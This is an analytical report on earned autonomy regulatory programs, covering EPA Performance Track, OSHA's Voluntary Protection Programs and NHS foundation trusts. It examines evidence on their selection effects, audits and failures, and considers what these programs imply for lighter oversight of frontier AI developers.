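# Earned autonomy programs and lighter oversight for trusted AI developers

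## How earned autonomy programs work

In an earned autonomy program, a regulator reduces its oversight of a company that has demonstrated good practice. The company applies, the regulator reviews its record or its management, and a successful applicant faces fewer inspections, less paperwork or quicker approvals than other firms in its industry. US agencies have run such programs for more than forty years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has excused selected workplaces from routine inspections since 1982, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did much the same for selected facilities in its Performance Track program from 2000 to 2009, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a version for makers of medical software between 2017 and 2022. More recently, researchers and policymakers have proposed similar treatment for the few companies that build the most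 capable AI models.

Regulators offer earned autonomy partly because they have too few inspectors. The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash recount in The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (2014) that EPA officials reasoned that if they could identify the best facilities, they could send their enforcement staff to the worst ones. The regulator also gains information from members' documents and annual reports, and from their managers, who often know better than a visiting inspector where a plant could cut pollution cheaply. In return, the company gets speed, public recognition or relief from some rule. In *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programs, Coglianese and Nash report that firms that join tend to be larger than others, release more toxic substances and already face more regulation.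 Inspectors watch such firms most closely, so these firms benefit most from relief.

These gains require money and staff time. EPA spent about $352 million in 2006 on recruitment, applications, grants and administration for its voluntary programs, many of which offered only advice or publicity. Assessing good firms also leaves officials less time for bad ones. Programs with large rewards tend to stay small, because agencies set strict admission rules for them and few firms then think it worth applying. Researchers call this the participation paradox.

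### Origins in regulatory theory and English hospitals

OSHA's program is older than the theory people now use to explain such schemes. That theory comes mainly from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who wanted to end a long dispute between advocates of punishment and advocates of persuasion. The book's central device is an enforcement pyramid, which Baldwin and Black (2008) summarize in *Really Responsive Regulation*. Persuasion forms the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and finally license revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom with every firm, moves up when a firm fails to comply, and moves back down when the firm cooperates.

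Earned autonomy takes from this the idea that a firm's own conduct should decide how heavily the state regulates it. The pyramid starts with gentle treatment, which a firm can lose, whereas an earned autonomy program starts with full oversight and a firm must qualify for anything lighter. The later theory made some room for this approach by adding a "pyramid of supports" to the pyramid of sanctions, which Braithwaite describes in *Responsive regulation*, on the view that industry leaders can raise standards and help laggards improve. But Braithwaite has also doubted that rewards do much good, arguing in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that punishment is the more useful tool for regulators because firms tend to game rewards.

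Baldwin and Black record another objection, that a regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may not have time to climb the pyramid one step at a time and may need to start near the top.

"Earned autonomy" became the name of a policy in England's National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s. The principle was that the highest performing organizations would get less central control and more freedom in how they operate (Mannion, Goddard and Bate, *Aligning incentives and motivations in health care*, 2007). The government first planned to grade every NHS organization green, yellow or red. A green organization had to meet all the core national targets and score in the top quarter on a wider set of measures. It would then get lighter monitoring and automatic access to certain funds, while inspectors would visit red organizations every two years instead of every four. By September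 2001 the health secretary, Alan Milburn, had replaced the traffic lights with star ratings and announced ten new freedoms for the best hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, including the right to set up spin-off companies (*Top trusts given trading freedoms*, Public Finance, 2001).

Foundation trusts followed in 2004. Only trusts with the top rating of three stars could apply, and those that succeeded could keep their surpluses, borrow money and offer more competitive pay. A health minister told Parliament that the new status "came out of the system of earned autonomy" (Hansard, 2003).

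Earned autonomy was a weaker incentive for hospitals than its designers had hoped. For *Decentralization strategies and provider incentives in healthcare* (2005), Mannion, Goddard and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of all 173 acute hospital trusts in England and interviewed senior managers at eight of them. Many senior managers did not consider the freedoms on offer especially valuable. Exworthy, in *An informed decision?*, adds that few foundation trusts made full use of their freedom, because it brought higher risks, they lacked the capacity, and subtle forms of central control persisted. The government's recent ten-year plan for the NHS nevertheless revives the idea. A private company competing to reach the market first may well value faster approval more than a public hospital values the right to borrow.

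### Six questions to ask of any program

Programs based on this general idea vary widely in what they require and what they offer in return. They can be compared using six questions.

1. What does the entry test measure, and against whom? The entry test is the evidence a company must present for admission. It may consist of results, such as injury rates or emissions, or of an organizational appraisal, which is an assessment of how a company works rather than of one product. The regulator may compare the applicant with a fixed standard, with its own past or with its peers; the NHS traffic lights used both a standard and a ranking. A regulator that examines only applicants cannot tell whether its members outperform firms that never applied, and Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track’s Postmortem*, found that nobody could show Performance Track's members to be top performers.

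2. What oversight does the regulator give up? At the modest end are programmed inspections, which the regulator schedules in advance without any accident or complaint to prompt them. Giving up the review of a product before it goes on sale is a larger concession. Larger still is delegated authority, legal power for a company's own staff to make findings on the regulator's behalf.

3. What baseline oversight remains? Baseline oversight means the inspections, reports and legal duties that continue to apply to members. If inspectors still come after every serious accident and every worker's complaint, the loss of a scheduled visit may matter little. If the scheduled visit was the only way to discover a problem, it matters a good deal.

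4. Who checks members afterward, and with whose data? The checker may be the regulator, an outside auditor or the company itself. In December 2001 Britain's National Audit Office named nine NHS trusts in a report on inappropriate adjustments to waiting lists, and waiting lists were among the things that the star ratings rewarded. A member of the House of Lords asked whether any of the nine still enjoyed earned autonomy freedoms. The minister replied that none had held three stars and that the department was reviewing their ratings, as Hansard (2002) records. In the United States, some participants in a voluntary greenhouse gas registry reported reductions while their emissions rose, and Coglianese and Nash link this to weak monitoring by the Department of Energy.

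5. What triggers removal, and does it happen? Removal is the loss of member status and the return of full oversight. Written grounds for removal mean little if the regulator never acts on them. The threat can also fade as a program grows. Marini, Miraldo and colleagues (2007), in *Foundation Trusts in the NHS*, pointed out that revoking a foundation trust's license would be a weaker remedy once every trust held one.

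6. Does the law authorize the arrangement? An agency usually has discretion over where it sends its inspectors, but it needs legal authority to excuse a company from a duty that a legislature has imposed. Agencies often set up voluntary programs by administrative action, which spares them a long legislative fight. A program with no statute behind it is also easier for the next administration to close.

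### The selection effect

Agencies cannot show that a program works just by comparing its members' records with those of other firms, though they like to publish the comparison. Members often have better records, but this may be a selection effect, meaning that good performers joined rather than that the program improved them. An agency that admits only firms with clean records will have members with clean records before the program has done anything. Coglianese and Nash add that the pressures and internal traits that lead a firm to join continue to shape its behavior afterward. Governments rarely record how firms performed before a program began, and comparable figures for non-members are seldom available.

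English foundation trusts had lower costs than other trusts before they gained new freedoms, so a simple comparison made after the policy began could wrongly credit those freedoms for the difference. Marini and colleagues found that in 2000/01, years before any trust had foundation status, the hospitals that later gained it already had costs about 6.2 points below those of other trusts, on an index that adjusts for the mix of patients and sets the national average at 100. In 2004/05, the first year of the policy, the gap was about 3.9 points.

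The study compared how foundation trusts and other trusts changed from before the policy to after it. This was meant to separate the policy's effect from everything else that happened to hospitals in 2004 and from existing differences between the two groups. The three comparison groups were all 148 other trusts, the 53 that had three stars but had not become foundation trusts, and 70 that were statistically similar to the foundation trusts. The study found that the policy had made no significant difference to financial management. It covered only one year of results under the new status, so it could have missed a slower benefit. Such a benefit would also have been hard to find later, because foundation trusts no longer had to send the government the financial returns that the study relied on.

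Researchers met the same problem in EPA's 33/50 program, which encouraged companies in the 1990s to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash summarize the findings. Khanna and Damon credited the program with cutting releases by about 28 percent in its first three years. Vidovic and Khanna then found that firms had made most of the reductions before the program started, which suggests that some joined to claim credit for work already done. Gamper-Rabindran found that the apparent benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when she excluded two ozone-depleting substances that companies already had to phase out under the Montreal Protocol.

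Selection can also hide a benefit. Mexico's Clean Industry Program gave certified plants two years without inspections, and it attracted dirtier plants that had paid fines in the past. After the two years, members and non-members were equally likely to incur fines. That is an improvement if the members would otherwise have kept breaking the rules more often than non-members. Coglianese and Nash conclude from the studies they reviewed that measurable effects are generally small, and that programs do best where the government checks members' claims and mandatory regulation remains a real threat.

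### A hypothetical entry test

Even a useful entry test admits some firms it should reject. Suppose 100 companies apply to a program, and 20 of them have weak safety practices that the regulator cannot see directly. The test rejects 60 percent of the weak applicants and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of the strong ones.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected | 8 | 12 | 20 |
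| Admitted | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The test has halved the share of weak firms, from 20 percent of applicants to 10 percent of members. This may be a reasonable result for a program covering hundreds of small sites. With 500 members, about 50 would be weak, but an accident at any of them would harm mainly the people at or near that site. The regulator avoids hundreds of visits to well-run sites. It can also inspect a random sample of members to estimate how many are weak, remove those it finds and tighten the test.

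Now suppose the program has five members, each with the same 10 percent chance of being weak, and a serious failure at any one could be catastrophic. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one member is weak is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Without the test it would have been about 67 percent, so the test helps, but not nearly enough. To bring the figure below 5 percent, only about 1 percent of members could be weak, and the test would have to catch more than 96 percent of weak applicants instead of 60. Five companies are also too few to show how often the test is wrong, and the first sign of a mistaken admission might be the catastrophe itself. The regulator also doesn't free up many inspectors by reducing oversight of only five firms. The program's safety therefore has to come largely from the baseline oversight it keeps.

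### Frontier AI developers and safety frameworks

Frontier AI looks more like the second case. Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's 2025 law on these companies, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That leaves roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Each must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The harms at issue are large. SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets the threshold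 for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

People propose lighter oversight for such companies partly because their products change so quickly that a rule written for one generation of models can be out of date by the next. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, warn that acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting can leave society exposed. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the companies, and governments struggle to match their salaries. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants public supervisors to have wide access to these firms and suggests that firms that are open with them could earn a lighter touch, but warns that the same gap in pay and knowledge could leave supervisors too deferential. Others want to reward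 careful firms directly. A trusted-developer regime, meaning an earned autonomy program whose members are AI developers, might offer them a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability or enforcement if it meets stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one form, in which companies can receive reduced penalties or immunity if they find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

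## EPA Performance Track, 2000 to 2009

Performance Track was EPA's most prominent attempt at earned autonomy. The agency offered lighter oversight and public praise to individual facilities that could show good environmental management. Most members were factories, but some were post offices, research sites and resorts. Officials thought of regulated facilities as falling along a bell curve, with leaders at one end, laggards at the other, and a large group in the middle that obeyed the law but did little more. They hoped that rewarding the leaders would encourage the others to follow their example.

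EPA modeled Performance Track on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs and on two small pilots of its own, which Coglianese and Nash describe. The first, the Environmental Leadership Program, accepted 12 of 40 applicants in 1995. EPA's New England office ran the second, StarTrack, whose members audited themselves every year and hired an outside party every third year to certify the audits. The office wrote to 1,300 facilities and had 15 members by 1999. Managers complained about the cost and said EPA had not delivered the benefits it promised. Ira Leighton, who oversaw StarTrack, admitted that the agency knew "how to define bad" but not "what a good performer looks like." For the national program, officials wanted a simpler design that would cost members less.

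### How a facility joined

Facilities anywhere in the country, of any size and in any industry, could apply during either of two periods each year. The online application was 29 pages long, and applicants had to meet four requirements.

1. **Compliance.** The facility could have no criminal conviction for an environmental offense in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three. EPA staff searched the agency's enforcement databases, asked its program offices and the Department of Justice about the applicant, and then checked with their own enforcement office.
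2. **An environmental management system.** This is a set of internal procedures by which managers identify a plant's main environmental effects, set targets, assign responsibility, audit the results and correct problems. Until 2004 a facility could audit its own system. After that it needed an independent assessment.
3. **Goals beyond legal requirements.** The facility had to show two past improvements and commit to four more over the next three years. It chose them from categories such as energy use, air emissions and noise. EPA asked for "significant" goals but never defined how ambitious they had to be. Facilities with fewer than 50 employees needed half as many.
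4. **Community outreach.** The facility had to describe how it would learn of local concerns, respond to them and keep residents informed.

A senior manager signed the application form and certified that the facility complied with the law. A contractor checked it for gaps, and EPA's regional staff worked with the applicant to fill them, often over several rounds. The agency promised a decision within 90 days and admitted facilities without a prior site visit.

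EPA accepted 783 of 1,044 applications, or 75 percent, over the life of the program. Compliance problems accounted for 31 percent of the unsuccessful applications, and weak management systems for only 6 percent, or about 16 applications. EPA recorded no reason for another 35 percent.

Reviewing applications on paper was a poor way to judge management systems. When EPA staff visited 24 members in 2003, they found substandard systems at 15 of them, almost as many as the paper review ever caught. EPA chose which members to visit, so the proportion may not hold for the whole program. In response, the agency asked facilities to withdraw and introduced the independent assessment, and the problems became less common afterward.

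### What members received

EPA made Performance Track members a low priority for programmed inspections. The benefit was limited because states do much of the day-to-day enforcement of federal environmental law. By September 2006, only 15 states had agreed to treat members similarly, some with conditions. EPA itself had discouraged the other states by judging their agencies partly on how many inspections they carried out. Three of the five members that Coglianese and Nash studied closely had still been inspected recently.

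Members also had less paperwork. A final rule in the Federal Register (2004) let them keep hazardous waste on site without a permit for up to 180 days, or 270 in certain cases, two or three times the normal limit. It also simplified their reports under one set of Clean Air Act rules. Members could renew water permits faster, and from 2006 they could apply to inspect some hazardous waste tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly.

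The remaining reward was praise. EPA issued press releases, wrote to elected officials, gave awards that only members could win, and let facilities fly a Performance Track flag. Members' managers could also meet senior EPA officials.

The regulatory benefits were worth little money. EPA estimated in 2004 that they would save members about $700,000 over three years, which Coglianese and Nash put at about $1,350 per facility a year. That average looks too high, because EPA (2004) counted 344 members in April of that year, which works out to about $680 each a year. The higher figure would be right only if about 173 facilities shared the savings. Either amount might not cover the staff time spent on the application. Members surveyed by EPA in 2006 ranked regulatory incentives last among twelve reasons for joining.

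### Whether members were top performers

In *Former Administrator Leavitt Signs First Performance Track Rule*, EPA justified the special treatment by arguing that members' compliance history, measurable commitments and effective management distinguished them from other regulated facilities. But the agency collected no comparable information on the goals or management of plants that had not applied.

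In research partly funded by EPA, Coglianese and Nash examined the agency's Performance Track application records, analyzed toxic releases, compared five members with five similar non-members, and surveyed several thousand facilities.

The toxic-release data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal record to which heavy users of toxic chemicals must report. EPA did not use the inventory to choose members, so it provides an independent check on those choices. Among facilities that applied between June 2000 and February 2004, those EPA admitted released less on average than those it did not admit. The difference was about three million pounds in two of the three statistical models and about 850,000 pounds in the third. Only around 200 of the facilities had data, but the result suggests that the screening favored cleaner applicants.

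Weight is a crude measure of harm, however, because some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others. When the researchers weighted releases by risk, they found no statistically significant difference between admitted and rejected applicants.

They also had consultants compare 129 members with all the facilities that report to the inventory, using an EPA model that accounts for toxicity and the number of people exposed. Sixty-four percent of the members ranked in the riskier half, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if members had been typical. The model does not adjust for a plant's size, output or industry, so a well-run chemical works near a city can easily rank worse than a badly run workshop in the country. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well members managed their plants, but it does mean that EPA was giving low inspection priority to some sites where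 a failure could harm many people.

### The Inspector General's audit

The EPA Office of Inspector General examined the program in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). The auditors found no clear plans connecting the program's activities with its goals and no measures of whether it achieved its intended results. Of 30 facilities whose commitments they assessed, only two had met all of them within a three-year cycle.

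EPA replied that many of the commitments were "stretch goals" that nobody could reasonably expect facilities to meet in full. It pointed out that the facilities had together met more than half of their commitments, and called this a significant success.

The auditors' figure and EPA's are compatible. Most facilities made four commitments. A facility with an even and independent chance of meeting each one would meet all four about 6 percent of the time, or about two facilities in 30. The low number therefore does not by itself mean that members made little effort. But EPA also could not show that meeting half of the commitments was a success, because members had set their own and EPA had no way to grade their difficulty.

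Coglianese and Nash report that the auditors also made a rough comparison with industry averages. Of 27 members, 22 released less toxic material than the average facility in their sector, and 22 of 35 had better compliance records. EPA said this confirmed that its members "lead their peers in environmental performance." That claim was too strong, because a few very dirty plants can raise a sector's average until most plants fall below it, and the auditors did not report how far below it the members were. The other 13 of the 35 had more compliance problems than their sector's average, yet EPA was telling its inspectors to give them low priority.

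### Closure and the RAND assessment

Environmental groups had been attacking the program since 2005. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned EPA not to confuse correlation with causation when it credited the program with members' improvements. In 2006 the Environmental Integrity Project named 14 members that appeared to have violated federal environmental law at least six times in the previous three years. It also complained that some members were releasing more toxic pollution than before they joined. EPA answered that part of the increase came from higher production and new methods of estimating releases.

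On December 9, 2008, the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a front-page investigation by John Sullivan and John Shiffman headlined "Green Club an EPA Charade." The reporters questioned the record of an Olin Corporation plant in Tennessee and pointed to companies that had facilities in Performance Track and still paid fines for environmental violations. They also quoted Lisa Jackson, who called the program "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value." Six days later, President-elect Obama announced that he would nominate her to run EPA. Jackson announced the program's end on March 16, 2009, and it formally closed on May 14.

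Jackson's official explanation was that the program belonged to "a different era." The staff time it required probably mattered too. About 18 people worked on Performance Track at headquarters and the equivalent of 15 more in the regions, or roughly one for every 17 members, and some EPA staff thought the agency should spend that time on regulation. In its final report, EPA credited members with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water and cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 366,948 metric tons, among other gains. But it had not checked what non-members achieved over the same years, and they also had a reason to save water and energy, since doing so saves money.

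*An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Hassell, Clancy and colleagues, 2010) was more favorable. EPA had commissioned the report from the research organization RAND shortly before the program closed. It concluded that the program had "mixed success" and that EPA should keep looking for new approaches to complement traditional regulation. It recommended clearer program designs, independent evaluation and new ways to validate environmental performance independently.

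They also traced some of the trouble to an early decision. EPA had planned a second, more demanding tier called the Stewardship Track, but dropped it because officials could not agree on what to require and some feared that a higher tier would imply that existing members were not at the top. With only one tier, a facility earned its benefits by getting in, and EPA had nothing more to offer it for doing better.

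RAND's view is compatible with most of what Coglianese and Nash found. They also thought members were decent environmental performers, but they doubted that a better version of the program could ever have grown large enough to change much.

### The participation paradox

EPA's managers kept trying to add benefits to attract more members. The participation paradox made recruiting harder. Coglianese and Nash illustrate this paradox by comparing Performance Track with two other EPA programs.

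Performance Track fell between two other EPA programs, 33/50 and Project XL, in its demands, rewards and membership. To join 33/50, a company only had to write a letter promising to cut its releases of at least one listed chemical by any amount. About 1,300 companies did so, and in up to 40 percent of cases EPA could not quantify the promise. Project XL was at the other extreme. EPA would consider waiving almost any rule for a company that could do better for the environment without it. Only about 50 facilities took part, and Intel's agreement alone took 100 meetings of four to six hours each.

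The researchers then scored 29 EPA programs for the strictness of their entry requirements and the size of their benefits. SunWise, which sent members a packet of information about sun protection, had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, which offered relief from some federal procedures for testing chemicals, had eight. Several states run programs with more than one tier, and these follow the same pattern, with fewer members in the tiers that offer more.

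| State program | Members in the easiest tier | Members in the most demanding tier |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2011 | 97 | just over 12 |
| Virginia, 2012 | 150 | 38 |
| Wisconsin, about 2013 | 82 | 6 |

*Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) attributes the pattern to politics. Officials who reward a company they regulate will be blamed if the company turns out not to deserve it, so they protect themselves with stricter screening. When EPA proposed larger benefits for Performance Track members in 2005, environmental groups objected that the entry test was too weak to justify them. EPA made only modest changes, the most notable being the monthly tank inspections. ISO 14001, a private international standard for environmental management systems, had similar requirements and offered no regulatory relief, yet it had about ten times as many US members as Performance Track.

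These figures can't fully distinguish between a demanding tier that is small because companies decline to join and one that is small because few could qualify. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control for the number of eligible facilities, and their scores are rough. But there is some direct evidence that eligible plants stayed away from Performance Track.

### Extroverts and leaders

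That evidence comes from the five matched pairs, each made up of a member plant and a plant that had never applied, in the same industry and with a similar workforce, compliance record and community. The non-members appeared to be eligible. Their managers described joining as a distraction from running the plant, and one said, "You just can't do everything." Managers at member plants often called joining an easy decision, because they already did most of what EPA asked and their bosses liked the idea.

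The members stood out mainly in how much they cared about public visibility. Their managers described membership as advertising and valued good relations with regulators and neighbors. Coglianese and Nash called the members organizational "extroverts." In the survey, 75 percent of Performance Track applicants belonged to some other voluntary program, compared with 31 percent of non-applicants. Applicants also put more weight on government recognition and worried less about closer government scrutiny. But the two groups rated exemption from inspections almost equally valuable, so a wish to avoid inspectors does not seem to explain who applied.

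The study is better evidence that members were outgoing than that they were no cleaner than other plants. The researchers chose pairs with similar compliance records, which made a large difference in environmental performance less likely. They also studied only five pairs, and the survey response rate was only about a third among applicants and a fifth among other facilities. EPA had made community outreach an entry requirement, so it is not surprising that members were good at it.

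Such members can still be useful because they let officials see how a plant works. From its visits, EPA learned that management systems tend to deteriorate without outside certification. But the program probably had little influence beyond its members, since 52 percent of respondents at the other facilities in the survey had never heard of it.

### Whether these findings would hold for frontier AI

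The participation paradox might not hold for AI developers. Officials would probably still ask more of applicants when they offered more, because the public would know every member by name and the agency would have to defend each admission. But a demanding application would be less likely to deter these companies. A Performance Track member saved perhaps $1,000 a year. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million could easily afford a long application if it led to faster model approval or protection from lawsuits. Intel attended its hundred meetings because it wanted relief from rules that affected its business.

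If only five to eight companies are eligible, all of them may well apply. An agency that admitted them all would have no laggards to focus its inspections on and no non-members to compare them with. Rejecting a company would be difficult because customers and investors would see the decision as a public judgment of its safety. Officials would be tempted to coach a weak applicant until its paperwork passed, much as EPA did. The paradox could return if membership imposed a serious burden, such as long delays before releasing a model.

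The extrovert finding rests on average differences between large groups, so nobody could repeat it with so few AI developers. But an entry test that relied on documents and meetings would still favor companies that present themselves well. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so having one would not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. An agency would need to examine a company's internal practices before admitting it, which EPA did not do.

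### Answers to the six questions

1. **What did the entry test measure, and against whom?** It measured compliance, management procedures, self-chosen goals and outreach, mostly from the applicant's own account. EPA compared each facility with fixed criteria and with its own past, never with its peers.

2. **What oversight did EPA give up?** It gave up some programmed inspections and some reporting, and it allowed longer waste storage. None of the main benefits changed a limit on emissions.

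3. **What baseline oversight remained?** Members still had to obey environmental law and their permits, and inspectors could still come when they had reason to suspect a violation. Heavy users of toxic chemicals still reported their releases publicly. About half of all members held no major environmental permit, so EPA had relatively little oversight of them to relax.

4. **Who checked members afterward, and with whose data?** Members reported their own progress each year and reapplied every three years. EPA made about 250 site visits over the life of the program, enough to reach less than a third of the facilities it admitted.

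5. **What triggered removal, and did it happen?** EPA asked 82 facilities to leave or declined to renew them, about one in ten of those it admitted. Another 154 left by choice. Coglianese and Nash give reasons for 49 of the removals. The most common was failure to file an annual report, followed by a deficient management system. Some facilities also lost their place for breaking environmental rules or for problems with their commitments.

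6. **Did the law authorize it?** EPA created the program by administrative action and could lower members' inspection priority with internal memoranda. It needed formal rules to change their legal duties on waste and air reports. EPA's *Revision Checklist 204 Summary* lists the 2004 waste rule as optional for states, and only 16 agreed to allow the longer storage. Because no statute required the program, the new administration could end it with a notice in the Federal Register, and members lost their benefits.

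## OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) were a model for Performance Track and have continued for more than seventeen years since it ended. They cover individual worksites, such as a chemical plant or a post office, that have good safety management and low injury rates, and OSHA excuses these sites from programmed inspections. Williams, who runs the association of VPP members, traces the idea in *Testimony to the United States House of Representatives Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2025) to 1979, when building unions, contractors and California's safety agency agreed on a self-inspection program for the construction of the San Onofre nuclear plant. The United Steelworkers, a union with members at many of the sites, reports in its *Statement for the Record* (2025) that the number of participants fell from a peak of 2,436 in 2010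 to 1,883 in 2024.

### How a site qualifies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the design in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). There are three levels.

| Level | Intended for | On-site review | Length of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Sites with exemplary safety systems | Every 3 to 5 years | No limit |
| Merit | Sites with good systems that could reach Star within three years | Every 18 to 24 months | Usually 3 years |
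| Star Demonstration | Sites whose systems differ from the usual model, such as temporary construction sites | Every 12 to 18 months | 5 years |

More than 95 percent of the sites in the federal program held Star status. Twenty-two states ran their own versions.

Until 2026, OSHA required sites to have a four-element safety system in place for at least a year before joining.

1. **Management leadership and employee involvement.** Senior managers commit to a written safety program, and workers help carry it out.
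2. **Worksite analysis.** The employer understands the hazards at the site and can recognize new ones.
3. **Hazard prevention and control.** The employer has clear procedures for dealing with those hazards, such as a system for tracking each one until someone fixes it.
4. **Safety and health training.** Managers and workers learn how to avoid the hazards.

The site also had to be free of open enforcement actions and could have no willful violation in the previous three years.

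OSHA also tests Star sites on two injury rates, both per 100 full-time workers. One counts all recordable injuries and illnesses, and the other counts only those that lead to time off work, restricted duties or a job transfer. A site's three-year average must be below its industry's national average for at least one of the three most recent years. OSHA adopted this benchmark in 2003 through a Federal Register notice because industry averages can swing from year to year. It is easier to meet in industries where injuries are falling. If an industry's average fell from 3.0 to 2.7 to 2.4, a site averaging 2.8 would still pass.

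Unlike EPA, OSHA visits every applicant before admitting it. About three to five OSHA staff spend around four days at the site. They check the four elements, interview managers and workers, walk through the site and verify its injury rates. The site must correct any hazards they find before it can join.

Volunteers from member companies, whom OSHA trains and calls Special Government Employees, do part of this work. OSHA had 1,161 of them in August 2025, and more than 70 percent of on-site evaluations included at least one, according to *Remarks for Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association 2025 Safety+ Symposium* by OSHA's acting head (Laihow, 2025). The volunteers save OSHA staff time and often know the work well. They have some reason to be strict, because a bad member embarrasses the others, but also to be lenient, because someone from the site may one day review theirs.

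OSHA exempts members only from programmed inspections. It still inspects a member site after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint, and members must still follow all of its safety standards.

### The GAO audit

Membership, including the state programs, grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. GAO attributed much of this growth to OSHA's own efforts. The national office gave its ten regions targets totaling 1,381 new sites over six years, and the regions approved 1,108. OSHA also enrolled seven of its own area offices to set an example for other federal agencies. Several regional administrators told GAO that they would struggle to expand the program further with their existing staff.

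GAO reviewed a random sample of 184 files from the federal Star program. It also reviewed every federal site where it knew of a death between January 2003 and August 2008, a total of 32 deaths at 30 sites. OSHA let 17 of these sites stay in the program until their next scheduled review and put five on conditional status for a year. Another five withdrew, and enforcement staff had not finished investigating the remaining three. One of the sites that stayed had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious.

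OSHA's manual required regional staff to reassess a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should remain in the program. The program's files contained no record that they had done so at any of the 30 sites where these deaths occurred. The deaths do not show that member sites were unusually dangerous, because GAO did not calculate a death rate and the program covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008.

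The injury-rate test did not reliably lead to sites' removal either. In 2007, 12 percent of sites had at least one three-year rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had been above average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site.

OSHA had commissioned one evaluation of the program, from Gallup. In 2005 Gallup surveyed all 834 sites then in the federal program, but only 34 percent completed the questionnaire. Nobody checked the injury figures that sites supplied, and the study did not account for other reasons those figures might have changed. Two-thirds of the report dealt with members' mentoring and outreach to other companies. GAO concluded that the findings were neither reliable nor valid. OSHA officials accepted that the study had limitations but planned no other evaluation, because they considered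 members' low injury rates the best measure of success.

OSHA agreed with GAO's recommendations to document what its regions did after deaths and serious injuries, make sure the regions followed the program's rules, and set goals and measures for the program's performance.

### The Inspector General's audits

Four years later, the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General found many of the same problems. It concluded in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) that 236 of 1,834 participants, or 13 percent, did not fully protect their workers. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average for two or three years running. Inspectors had cited the other 79 for serious, willful or repeat violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals. Of those 79, 55 remained in the program with no change in status.

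A site with a high injury rate could stay in the program for up to six years. OSHA waited until the site's three-year average was too high (for small sites, the average of the best three years out of four), then gave it two more years to bring the rate down. Of the 108 sites with high rates over three years, 28 had no recorded action or had not received the improvement plan that OSHA's policy required.

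OSHA also had trouble keeping track of its members. The national office and the ten regions kept 11 separate databases and did not reconcile them. The national list of applicants had 141 names and the regional lists had 152, but only 19 applicants appeared on both.

David Michaels, then head of OSHA, accepted the criticism of the agency's data but called the 13 percent figure misleading. He argued that injury rates vary a lot, especially at small businesses, and are only one of many things OSHA considers. A site with a high rate is not necessarily failing to protect its workers.

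This is a good objection for small sites. Suppose an industry averages three injuries per 100 workers a year. A site with 50 workers and average safety would expect 4.5 injuries over three years. A site half as dangerous would expect 2.25, but if injuries occur independently, it would still exceed the average, with five or more injuries, about 8 percent of the time. For a site with 145 workers, the median size of a member in 2008, that chance is below 1 percent. Since 39 percent of members had fewer than 100 workers that year, bad luck could explain many of the high rates. Luck also weakens the entry test, because a 50-worker site of average safety would fall below the average injury rate slightly more than half the time. OSHA therefore has good reason to look at more than the injury rate, but also to look promptly when the rate is high.

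OSHA had changed its response to deaths a few months before the audit appeared. In a May 2013 memorandum, it told staff to mark a site inactive within ten days when a death or catastrophe led to an inspection. The region would then recommend whether to keep the site or terminate its membership. Oregon OSHA later added the revised procedures to the manual for its state program.

The change seems to have helped. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017), the Inspector General examined 23 participants that had reported a death or catastrophe since mid-2013 and found that OSHA had followed up appropriately in every case.

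The auditors were less confident that OSHA heard about every case. Many people at a member site work for contractors, and a contractor that reports a death may not mention that it happened at a VPP site. OSHA staff could make the connection only if they knew which contractors each member used. About 12 percent of participants did not have to supply this information, and OSHA did not put what the others supplied into a system its area offices could search. One site reported 1,478 contract workers without naming any of their 97 employers. The auditors did not identify a death that OSHA had missed, and they rejected the hotline complaint that had prompted the audit. OSHA agreed to improve its procedures.

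### Self-reported injury data

OSHA relies on member sites to report their own injury rates each year, and a site whose rates rise too far can lose its membership. This gives managers a reason to record fewer injuries. Some employees told GAO that managers used the rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, makes the same complaint about incentives in *Letter Opposing Legislation That Would Reduce OSHA's Ability to Effectively Protect Workers*.

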